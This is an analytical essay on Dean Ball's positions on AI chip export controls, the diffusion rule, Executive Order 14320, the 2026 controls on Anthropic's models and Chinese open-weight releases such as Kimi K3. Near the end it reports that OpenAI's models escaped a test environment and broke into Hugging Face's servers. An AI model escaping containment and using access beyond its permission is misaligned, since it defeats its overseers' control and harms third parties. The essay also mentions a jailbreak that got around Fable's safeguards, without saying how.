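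The rule also introduced the first controls on model weights, covering closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open ones, because restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. Ball understood the rule to forbid tier 2 countries from hosting advanced closed weights at all. That seems to be a misreading, because the bureau's announcement includes an exception for American and allied companies that deploy such models outside arms-embargoed countries.

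### "Rules beget rules"

Ball briefly criticized the rule in his Lawfare article on DeepSeek, calling it dense and complex and warning that it could make Chinese AI hardware more appealing to countries as different as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. He did not ask Trump to scrap it. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued similarly, and at greater length, that limits on about 150 middle-tier countries would reduce demand for American chips and give those countries a reason to build computing systems without them.

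This worry was reasonable in the long run but less so in 2025, when Huawei made few chips compared with Nvidia and so had few to sell to countries that wanted to switch. The American government also made switching riskier. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bureau warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips would violate American export controls.

Ball published *Diffusion Confusion*, his fullest statement on the subject, in Hyperdimensional on 16 January 2025, while still at Mercatus. He begins with eighteenth-century Britain, which banned exports of textile machinery and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice, took the knowledge to America anyway, and Francis Cabot Lowell memorized designs in British factories. Within a few decades American mills matched or surpassed British ones, and Americans were selling machines to the countries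 Britain had refused to supply.

Ball had described the 2022 chip controls as either the wisest or the most disastrous decision of Biden's presidency, and he doesn't decide which in the essay. But he doubted that the United States had a choice. American AI companies were already short of compute, and he thought politicians would not have tolerated the sale of a million chips to China that those companies could blame for the shortage. He also argued that it was too late to reverse the policy, since China was committed to building its own chip industry and would not stop if Americans sold it more chips. This is hard to reconcile with his remark eight months later that selling chips to keep China dependent was a very reasonable strategy.

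The textile story fits algorithms better than chips, because a visitor can memorize the design of a loom but not that of a modern chip factory. One reader offered China as a counterexample, since its dynasties kept silk-making secret for a thousand years.

Ball's main complaint is that regulation keeps growing, because companies find a way around each rule and officials respond with a longer one. In under 30 months, the United States had gone from "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's slogan for strict controls on a few items, to managing AI worldwide through most of a thousand pages of rules. No member of Congress had voted on any of them. Four departments (Commerce, Energy, State and Defense) also had to review each large license, and a tied vote meant refusal.

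Ball thought the rule would change surprisingly little. American firms already dominated data center construction, most AI compute was already in the United States, and few countries were trying to buy hundreds of thousands of H100s. For those that were, such as the UAE, the new authorizations might be simpler than negotiating each deal separately. But he thought the rule would lock in assumptions, such as that the best graphics chips would stay scarce and that nobody would learn to train large models across scattered sites. If those assumptions failed, regulators would have a reason to treat an innovation as a threat.

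Even so, Ball admitted that the rule fixed gaps in earlier rules, and he saw no obvious way for Trump to undo it. He wrote that dropping the controls on model weights would be "an easy win", but that any real improvement would probably need a fundamentally different approach.

### Withdrawal without a replacement

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, that it would rescind it. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Ball had been at the White House for about a month, in an office that advises on science and technology and does not run export controls.

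The diffusion rule seems to be unenforced rather than repealed. A client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, records that the bureau promised to formalize the rescission in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later, and told its officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. More than a year later, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, still described this as a decision not to enforce, and the bureau's online rulebook lists the exception for small orders as current regulation.

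Exporters had to work out which older requirements still applied. Since November 2023 they had needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data center was. After the bureau stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, some apparently concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia could buy the chips without a license. According to Quartz (2026), the dispute was over whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through such subsidiaries without licenses.

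The bureau issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the ambiguity to the rollback of the diffusion rule. Nobody outside the trade seems to know how many chips were exported through this gap that year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* adds that data centers could keep using the chips they already had.

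### Executive Order 14320

Ball was the primary staff author of the administration's alternative, Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", which Trump signed when he introduced the AI Action Plan in July 2025. The order directed Commerce, the State Department, development finance agencies and others to run a program of full-stack exports, in which foreign governments would get chips, data centers, models and applications as one American package. The program would help American companies sell more AI computing abroad, whereas the diffusion rule would have let Washington decide how much each country could have.

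By the autumn the program had confused nearly everyone. Commerce asked companies whether it should clarify its definition of the "stack", and the companies had been waiting for Commerce to tell them. Ball, by now a private citizen at FAI, tried to help on 7 November 2025 in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*. The main purpose, he wrote, was to get AI data centers built in other countries. American companies were already doing this, so he gave several reasons for the government to get involved:

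- America and its allies lead in chips, cloud computing and models, but probably not forever, so they should use the advantage while they have it.
- Many governments want "sovereign AI", which in practice often means that important public services must run in data centers on their own soil. Many small data centers are less economical than a few big ones, and government loans can cover some of the difference.
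- Some strategically important countries might not get data centers in time, or at all, from the market alone.
- Extra demand would encourage TSMC to keep expanding chip production in the United States.
- If American firms, or foreign firms that follow American security standards, ran many of the world's data centers, governments might one day be able to cut off a criminal group. Ball's example is a Mexican drug cartel that uses AI at scale. He calls this a plausible benefit, and says the order itself did not create such a power.

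Selling chips and buildings alone would not achieve this. The United States could lend taxpayers' money for a data center abroad that ends up running Chinese models. Ball said that this would sell more American compute but would, if anything, be a strategic loss. The order therefore defined the stack as hardware (with its storage, cloud and networking), data pipelines, models, security measures and applications.

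The definition may not solve the problem. It determines what a seller must be able to offer, but a customer who rents computing power can usually load any open-weight model onto it. One of the packages Ball had in mind was a "model-vendor-neutral AWS option", in which customers of Amazon's cloud could choose their own models. The American models in such a package would still have to compete with free Chinese ones.

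Ball thought he and his fellow drafters had made one real mistake, which was asking industry to form "consortia", groups of firms that would together supply the whole stack. They wanted to offer foreign governments a simple menu, and they knew that hardly any company could supply everything alone. But the arrangement forced companies into awkward choices. Amazon, for example, works closely with Anthropic, down to the design of its chips, but also sells competing models through its cloud. The order didn't make clear whether the two should apply together or Amazon should apply as a neutral provider.

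Ball soon criticized his own executive order and proposed that the government take applications from individual firms instead. Each firm would have to show that it could credibly deliver every layer of the AI stack, with partners of its choice, and every firm selected would be eligible for loans and other help. Nearly all the plausible applicants were already making such deals, so the government could build on them. Ball, who joined OpenAI eight months later, said that OpenAI for Countries, the company's scheme for building data centers with foreign governments, was "close to exactly what I had in mind" for the program.

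Two commenters under the post questioned whether allies would be willing customers. One wrote that European banks were reconsidering their contracts with American cloud providers, and that Europe would accept a new dependence on American AI only if it were forced to or did so without realizing it. The other wrote that being an ally or a democracy no longer guaranteed respectful treatment from Washington, and asked how allies could trust the United States not to betray them when convenient. Better loans don't resolve that concern, and buying an American package that includes the models requires more trust than buying chips.

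### Chinese labs in foreign data centers

CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that hawks underrate how much strict controls encourage other countries to develop competing technology, and that doves who want to "flood the zone" with American products ignore how many of those products will end up in China and Russia. Renting chips is an especially easy way for China to use them because they never have to cross the border.

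The diffusion rule would have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. It limited how many chips could reach a country like Malaysia and put security conditions on the companies running large data centers there. The Congressional Research Service says the rule also aimed to restrict Chinese access through cloud services, and that rescinding it ended proposed controls on Chinese use of other companies' computing centers. But the rule would also have rationed chips for some 150 countries, most of which had nothing to do with Chinese access.

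The export program, as Ball describes it, did not deal with renting. More data centers abroad mean more places to rent from, unless their operators check who the customers are. His cartel example suggests how such checks could work, since an American operator that could cut off a cartel could also cut off a Chinese lab. Ball didn't make that connection. An operator with spare capacity also has little commercial reason to check its customers closely.

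The government returned to the problem in stages. Its January 2026 rule on selling H200s to China required exporters to know their customers and guard against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month.

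The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computing power. The estimate assumes a complete cutoff, and the rule is too new to show whether it will cause one. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 was one of the models that had seemed to close the gap with American labs that summer, so access to foreign chips probably mattered to competition at the frontier too.

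Ball was right that more rules would follow, though not quite in the way he described. He expected the diffusion rule to create problems that only further rules could fix. Instead, the government stopped enforcing it and spent the next 18 months closing gaps it had been meant to cover. The November rule supports his view that the diffusion rule was too broad, because it targets data centers based on whom they serve and doesn't affect a Malaysian hospital's computing. Officials could have written a similar rule in May 2025.

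### Export controls on American models

In June 2026 the same bureau applied export controls to an American AI company. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a strictly safeguarded commercial version of its powerful Mythos model. According to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026), the bureau ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

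The June order went much further than the controls on model weights that Ball had wanted Trump to drop. Those controls would have restricted copying a model's weights to certain countries, with an exception for American companies' own deployments, while the order restricted people's use of a model that stayed on its owner's servers. The diffusion rule was also public, so companies could read it and argue about it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish its order to Anthropic.

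In *Leviathan Waking*, published in Hyperdimensional on 16 June, Ball says that officials learned of a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic didn't, and the controls followed. He says repeatedly that important details are unclear, including how serious the jailbreak was. Ten days before the order imposing the controls, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of frontier models, which said that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing. Ball argued at the time that the executive order would create a licensing system in practice.

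He blamed both sides. He thought Anthropic, in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, should have known to move carefully whatever the written policy said. But he also thought officials had made a technical judgment about a jailbreak in a hurry, without much expertise and with political prejudices against the company. An article in Lawfare gives some support to the claim of prejudice, reporting that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities and that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, publicly celebrated the order.

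The episode also damaged the export program. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that month that the controls, imposed with about 90 minutes' notice, had confirmed foreign partners' fear that Americans would switch their models off. He had been asking governments to run public services on American AI, and Washington had just shown that it could cut off every foreigner's access to a model in an afternoon. Although the government later lifted the controls and Fable returned on 1 July with new guardrails, according to The AI Daily Brief's *Fable is Back*, foreign partners still had reason to fear another cutoff.

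On 26 June, Ball set out his alternative in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He disclosed that OpenAI was his "future (but still not current)" employer and said the views were his own. OpenAI had a direct interest because the government had already asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies.

Ball accepts that the security risks are serious, but he objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a lab must do to get permission, so officials will keep refusing until someone writes a standard. Meanwhile, labs earn back much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market, before competitors catch up. Investors in data centers are also counting on customers worldwide, and a hundred approved companies would not be enough to justify building a $100 billion data center. Ball's case for exports becomes an argument about the American economy,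 because much new investment in energy and heavy industry depends on expected demand from AI.

Ball proposes federal versions of the transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, with independent auditors to check that labs follow their own safety frameworks. The government would license the auditors and could either require certification or reward it, for example with protection from some lawsuits. National security agencies could still test models and work with labs on threats such as foreign hackers. Ball would regulate labs rather than individual models, partly because training becomes so much cheaper each year that any threshold based on a model's characteristics soon goes out of date. The same objection applies to the diffusion rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, though the rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open ones would have reduced the problem.

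Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) reach a similar position from a more dovish starting point. They argue that the United States can't use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, but can regulate it better at home without stifling competition. Ball himself raises an obvious weakness in his version, which is that the auditors would at first check companies against standards the companies wrote. He replies that the labs are currently best placed to write good standards, that there isn't much time, and that auditors working inside the labs could learn enough to improve the standards. He also concedes that the law and the auditing bodies would take time to set up, and expected the existing arrangement to last at least a few more months.

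## Open-weight models, from DeepSeek to Kimi K3

Ball's plan for independent auditors works only on labs that American officials can reach. When the Chinese lab Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it did not send the model to Washington for the voluntary 30-day review, and Ball remarked, "I guess the program really is voluntary." Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model. Ball had supported open-weight releases since the first weeks of his newsletter, though he had warned in 2024 that he might one day no longer be able to.

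### Ball's case for openness

Ball first made the case for open models in January 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* He argued that a technology enriches a country mostly through widespread use, and that open models spread more easily than closed ones. A company can modify an open model, keep its data in-house and be sure that nobody will change the model without its consent. A historian can use one on old documents whose language would trigger a closed model's filters, and safety researchers can study its internals. Ball wanted the government to police illegal uses of AI rather than regulate the models. He liked a suggestion to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, since few people own enough GPUs to run a large model at home.

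By November 2024 the argument over open-weight models was about China. Reuters had reported that Chinese military researchers had used one of Meta's open Llama models. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said this showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier open-weight models. Ball and Keegan McBride replied in *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, published by Just Security, that the Llama model was ancient by AI standards and that China had much better models of its own. They thought policymakers should worry about whether the rest of the world would build on American or Chinese open models.

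Ball gave his strategic reasons that month in the Hyperdimensional essay *On Civilizational Triumph*. Programmers everywhere type English words such as "print" and "if", and they use free tools maintained by Americans under licenses that American courts usually interpret. He considers this one of the greatest victories in history, and America won it by giving software away. To set the standard again, he wrote, America would "almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI". Otherwise Chinese models might dominate in poorer countries while America, like BMW or Hermès, made luxury AI for the rich. He admitted that frontier AI might one day be too dangerous to release openly, which he would regret.

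Ball kept to this position in his Lawfare article on R1. He wrote that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks until models could do something truly dangerous, such as carry out large autonomous cyberattacks. He complained that the ENFORCE Act had nearly made it into the annual defense bill, and that Meta was the only American company releasing frontier open models to compete with China's. Later, in government, he helped develop the administration's language supporting open weights. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the Action Plan "explicitly champions open source".

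This support did not produce an American lead. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese labs the global default. Ball had feared that America would lose its leadership by banning open models, but it lost that leadership without a ban.

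A year after the essay on civilizational triumph, however, Ball was calling open-weight distribution "probably overrated" as a source of geopolitical strength. The two views are hard to reconcile, but they can both hold if widespread use of an open model gives its supplier little power over the users. A programming language ties its users down because all their code is written in it, whereas a company can swap one open model for another fairly easily. Ball had listed easy switching among the attractions of open source in January 2024.

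### Six observations on Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and the company promised the weights by 27 July. Ball, who had been at OpenAI for eleven days, posted six observations on X the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, reprints them in full:

1. K3 is very good, roughly equal in coding sessions to the best public models of early 2026, and distillation can't explain that away. It also uses a lot of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so it may not be cheap to run.
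2. It is surprising that the Chinese state allows such releases. Ball puts this 75 percent down to "strategic blindness", and the rest down to China's shortage of compute for serving customers and its usual habit of aggressive exporting.
3. Open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", because they deter further AI capex. Ball suspects that self-described accelerationists like them because governments can't control them.
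4. A world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. Ball calls this a "dystopian hellscape".
5. The Trump administration will probably realize that its best strategy is to surround Chinese open models with regulatory risk, so that banks and other regulated firms stay away.
6. Models like K3 make the world a little more dangerous, but not noticeably so yet.

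His judgment on distillation has held up fairly well. On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Mowshowitz agrees that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3, and one user found that K3 claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. But he thinks distillation far from fully explains the model, and he quotes a rough estimate that it produced 15 percent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains.

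### Forecast or advice?

Ball's remark about regulatory risk drew the most criticism. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's first AI czar and still advised the White House, called the use of regulatory uncertainty as a weapon "completely unacceptable". He accused the leading closed labs of having a duopoly and wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. 凤凰网's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reports both this criticism and Ball's reply that he had made a prediction, not a policy recommendation. *OpenAI боїться китайських ШІ моделей з відкритою вагою* (Sizov, 2026) reports that Ball also backed away from the idea that open models necessarily slow the technology down. His remaining, narrower claim was that they discourage capital spending.

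Ball's wording made it easy for his critics to misread him. He had called regulatory risk the administration's "best strategy" and described how to carry it out. Agencies would issue vague warnings, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors, which "needn't be that well justified". He also advised against frightening the big cloud companies so much that start-ups turned to sketchier hosts. Mowshowitz defends Ball but describes the passage as partly a subtle hint about how to carry out the strategy.

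Ball's forecast looked good within days. Axios reported that officials had considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. One source described a push to publicize possible backdoors, almost exactly what Ball had predicted. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then threatened sanctions over distillation. Ball also pointed out that several federal departments had already blocked their employees from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, responded by calling him AI's "village idiot" and saying that Congress had restricted only DeepSeek's models.

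Sacks's accusation raises the question of whether Ball's new job had changed his views. OpenAI had a lot at stake. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. Ball had written in 2024 that closed labs might well have an economic interest in persuading the government to ban open models.

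Ball answered by quoting his writing from that year, including the "sad day" passage, and said he stood by it. He said that nobody at OpenAI censored him, but that the hostility had made it effectively impossible to keep posting half-formed ideas for feedback. He wrote that his Twitter account had become "a form of commercial speech".

The record mostly supports him. He set his condition for abandoning open weights two years before he joined OpenAI, and wrote eight months before joining that they erode American labs' profits. His emphasis did change. In 2024 he treated diffusion as the main benefit of technology, but in the K3 post he treated investment at the frontier as the measure of progress. OpenAI's public position was also milder than his. A spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026),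 though the company had not explained how the national framework it wanted would treat open models.

### Do open weights deter investment?

Ball's capex argument depends on four premises: that good open models force closed labs to cut their prices, that extra sales don't make up the difference, that lower earnings reduce spending on chips and data centers, and that less spending slows AI development.

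A hypothetical lab spends $1 billion training a model and sells 500 trillion tokens before the next model replaces it. At a margin of $3 per million tokens, it recovers $1.5 billion, which covers the training and leaves money for a bigger successor. If open competitors push the margin down to $1, it recovers only $0.5 billion, half of what it spent.

Some evidence points to price pressure. Axios found that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models. American labs' share of OpenRouter tokens fell from about 70 to 30 percent in a year, according to *Kimi*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing. But OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so it probably exaggerates the shift. K3 itself isn't a great bargain. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens,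 against $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 needs more tokens to do the same work. By Wing's figures, K3 costs 94 cents per benchmark task, compared with 55 cents for GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model.

Ben Thompson goes further in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, doubting that Chinese models are cheaper to serve at all. He thinks they look cheap because OpenAI and Anthropic have more demand than compute and can charge far more than their costs. He expects prices to fall anyway once enough data centers come online, and the labs with the lowest costs to make the money. He expects those to be the frontier labs, because they have had months to optimize each level of capability before anyone else reaches it.

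Thompson also thinks the labs can make up in volume what they lose on price. The lab in the example would have to sell 1,000 trillion tokens at the lower margin to break even, and 1,500 trillion, triple its original sales, to earn what it did before. AI agents use enormous numbers of tokens, and he expects the market for inference to grow much faster than the cost of training.

The timing of the competition also matters. If the lab sells its 500 trillion tokens evenly over five months, and the margin drops from $3 to $1 when an open competitor appears, it needs two and a half months alone on the market to recover its billion. It earns $1.3 billion in total with four months alone and only $0.7 billion with one. Ball had made a similar point in June, when he wrote that labs earn back much of a model's cost in its first few months. So open models that stay half a year behind do limited damage,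 and the capex argument gets much stronger if the gap shrinks to weeks.

The step from labs' earnings to capex is weaker. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, accepts it in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, because labs with thinner margins have less to reinvest and investors who expect lower profits will put in less money. But whoever runs the open models also needs chips. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) estimates that the most capable version of K3 needs several million dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. Wing expects open models to move about $90 billion a year by 2030 from the labs to the companies that supply and run the hardware. That is an investor's guess, but it suggests that Ball's argument applies better to spending on training than to capex as a whole.

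Even if frontier spending falls, people can disagree about whether that counts as slowing AI down. Lambert agrees with Ball about the economics and welcomes the result, because cheaper models spread AI to more businesses while a slower frontier gives everyone more time to deal with new capabilities.

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) rejects more of the argument. He points out that Linux copied much of what Windows and macOS do and then became the foundation of Android and much of cloud computing, so investment moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. He also thinks Ball contradicts himself, because customers would switch away from frontier models only if those models weren't worth the premium.

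I don't think the contradiction is real, because a lab can keep customers' hardest tasks and still lose the routine work that pays for training. An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. Linux is an imperfect comparison, because thousands of contributors can improve it gradually, while somebody has to pay for a whole training run before there is a model to share.

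That upfront cost also explains the talk of "AI communism". Ball recalled that supposed accelerationists had lobbied him when he was in government for a federally funded data center, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away. So some advocates do think open models need public money. But Stout is right that a public good doesn't have to come from the state, and open-source software is the standard example. Nvidia has a commercial reason to give away its Nemotron models, because people who use them need chips.

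### Why China allows it

Ball's explanation, "strategic blindness," fits his view that Beijing is not AGI-pilled, but his own post contains a simpler one. He wrote that he might be fine with open models at K3's level of risk. Chinese officials could have understood the risk and reached the same conclusion, and Lambert thinks they probably did.

Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July left unclear whether China will keep allowing open-weight models. He called for openness and sharing, which many people took as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Mowshowitz expects Beijing to keep the benefits of openness for as long as it can and then clamp down hard.

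The other part of Ball's explanation, the compute shortage, is more awkward for American policy. Three days after launching K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of capacity. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of Brookings says publishing the weights lets such a company use "all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". He thinks American controls make open weights more attractive to Chinese labs but don't fully explain the choice.

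Other companies' behavior suggests he is right to be cautious. Meta released Llama openly when no export control limited its chips. Alibaba, which has its own cloud business, had kept its largest models closed but announced an open Qwen3.8 Max days after K3. Thompson suspects Xi's speech prompted this. He adds that cheap AI everywhere helps a country that makes the robots and other hardware AI will run on. Labs that are behind also have trouble charging for their models, as Ball said, and need another way to win users.

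Still, if controls cause even some of these releases, two of Ball's arguments conflict. In 2025 he defended chip controls because they would keep China from serving AI to the world. But a Chinese lab that can't get chips can publish its weights and let American cloud companies serve the model. According to Ball's capex argument, this cuts the profits that pay for American frontier models, so the controls would discourage the investment they are supposed to protect. Ball called open weights partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls" but did not draw this conclusion.

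The controls keep some of their value. When an American company hosts K3, it earns the revenue, and Thompson points out that whoever runs a model also collects data for improving the next one. Moonshot gains users it couldn't otherwise have served, but gets less money and data than if it had served them itself. By Ball's percentages, the compute shortage accounts for less than a quarter of why Beijing permits open releases, so selling China more chips would probably not end them.

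### How close the "sad day" is

In his correction, Ball wrote that frontier open-weight models were approaching the point where the national security risks would be too severe without a major technical breakthrough in safety, though he didn't think they had reached it. He expected governments to be less tolerant of the risk than he was, and thought Washington's informal licensing would make it hard for American companies to release the weights of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

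In January 2025, Ball had given a large autonomous cyberattack as an example of a dangerous capability, and such an attack was no longer far-fetched. On 21 July 2026, four days after his post, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. K3 seemed less capable than those models. In one private test, its security skills were near those of GPT-5.5, and another tester found it disappointing. Mowshowitz gave a 10 percent chance that people would regret the release and about a 2 percent chance that it would prove a serious mistake, but he expected an open model to match Mythos by the end of the year unless Beijing intervened. Lambert thought that even an open Mythos would do relatively minor harm.

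The Hugging Face break-in also became an argument for open weights. According to Stratechery, the company's security team first tried American models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model running on the company's own machines, to analyze more than 17,000 log entries.

Ball's 2024 idea of making cloud companies check their customers might still help with a model as large as K3, because running it takes a multimillion-dollar cluster, which few criminals own. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. However, capable models keep getting smaller. Ball warned in November 2024 that if dangerous models could run on ordinary hardware, governments'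 ability to keep them from China would be "essentially nil".
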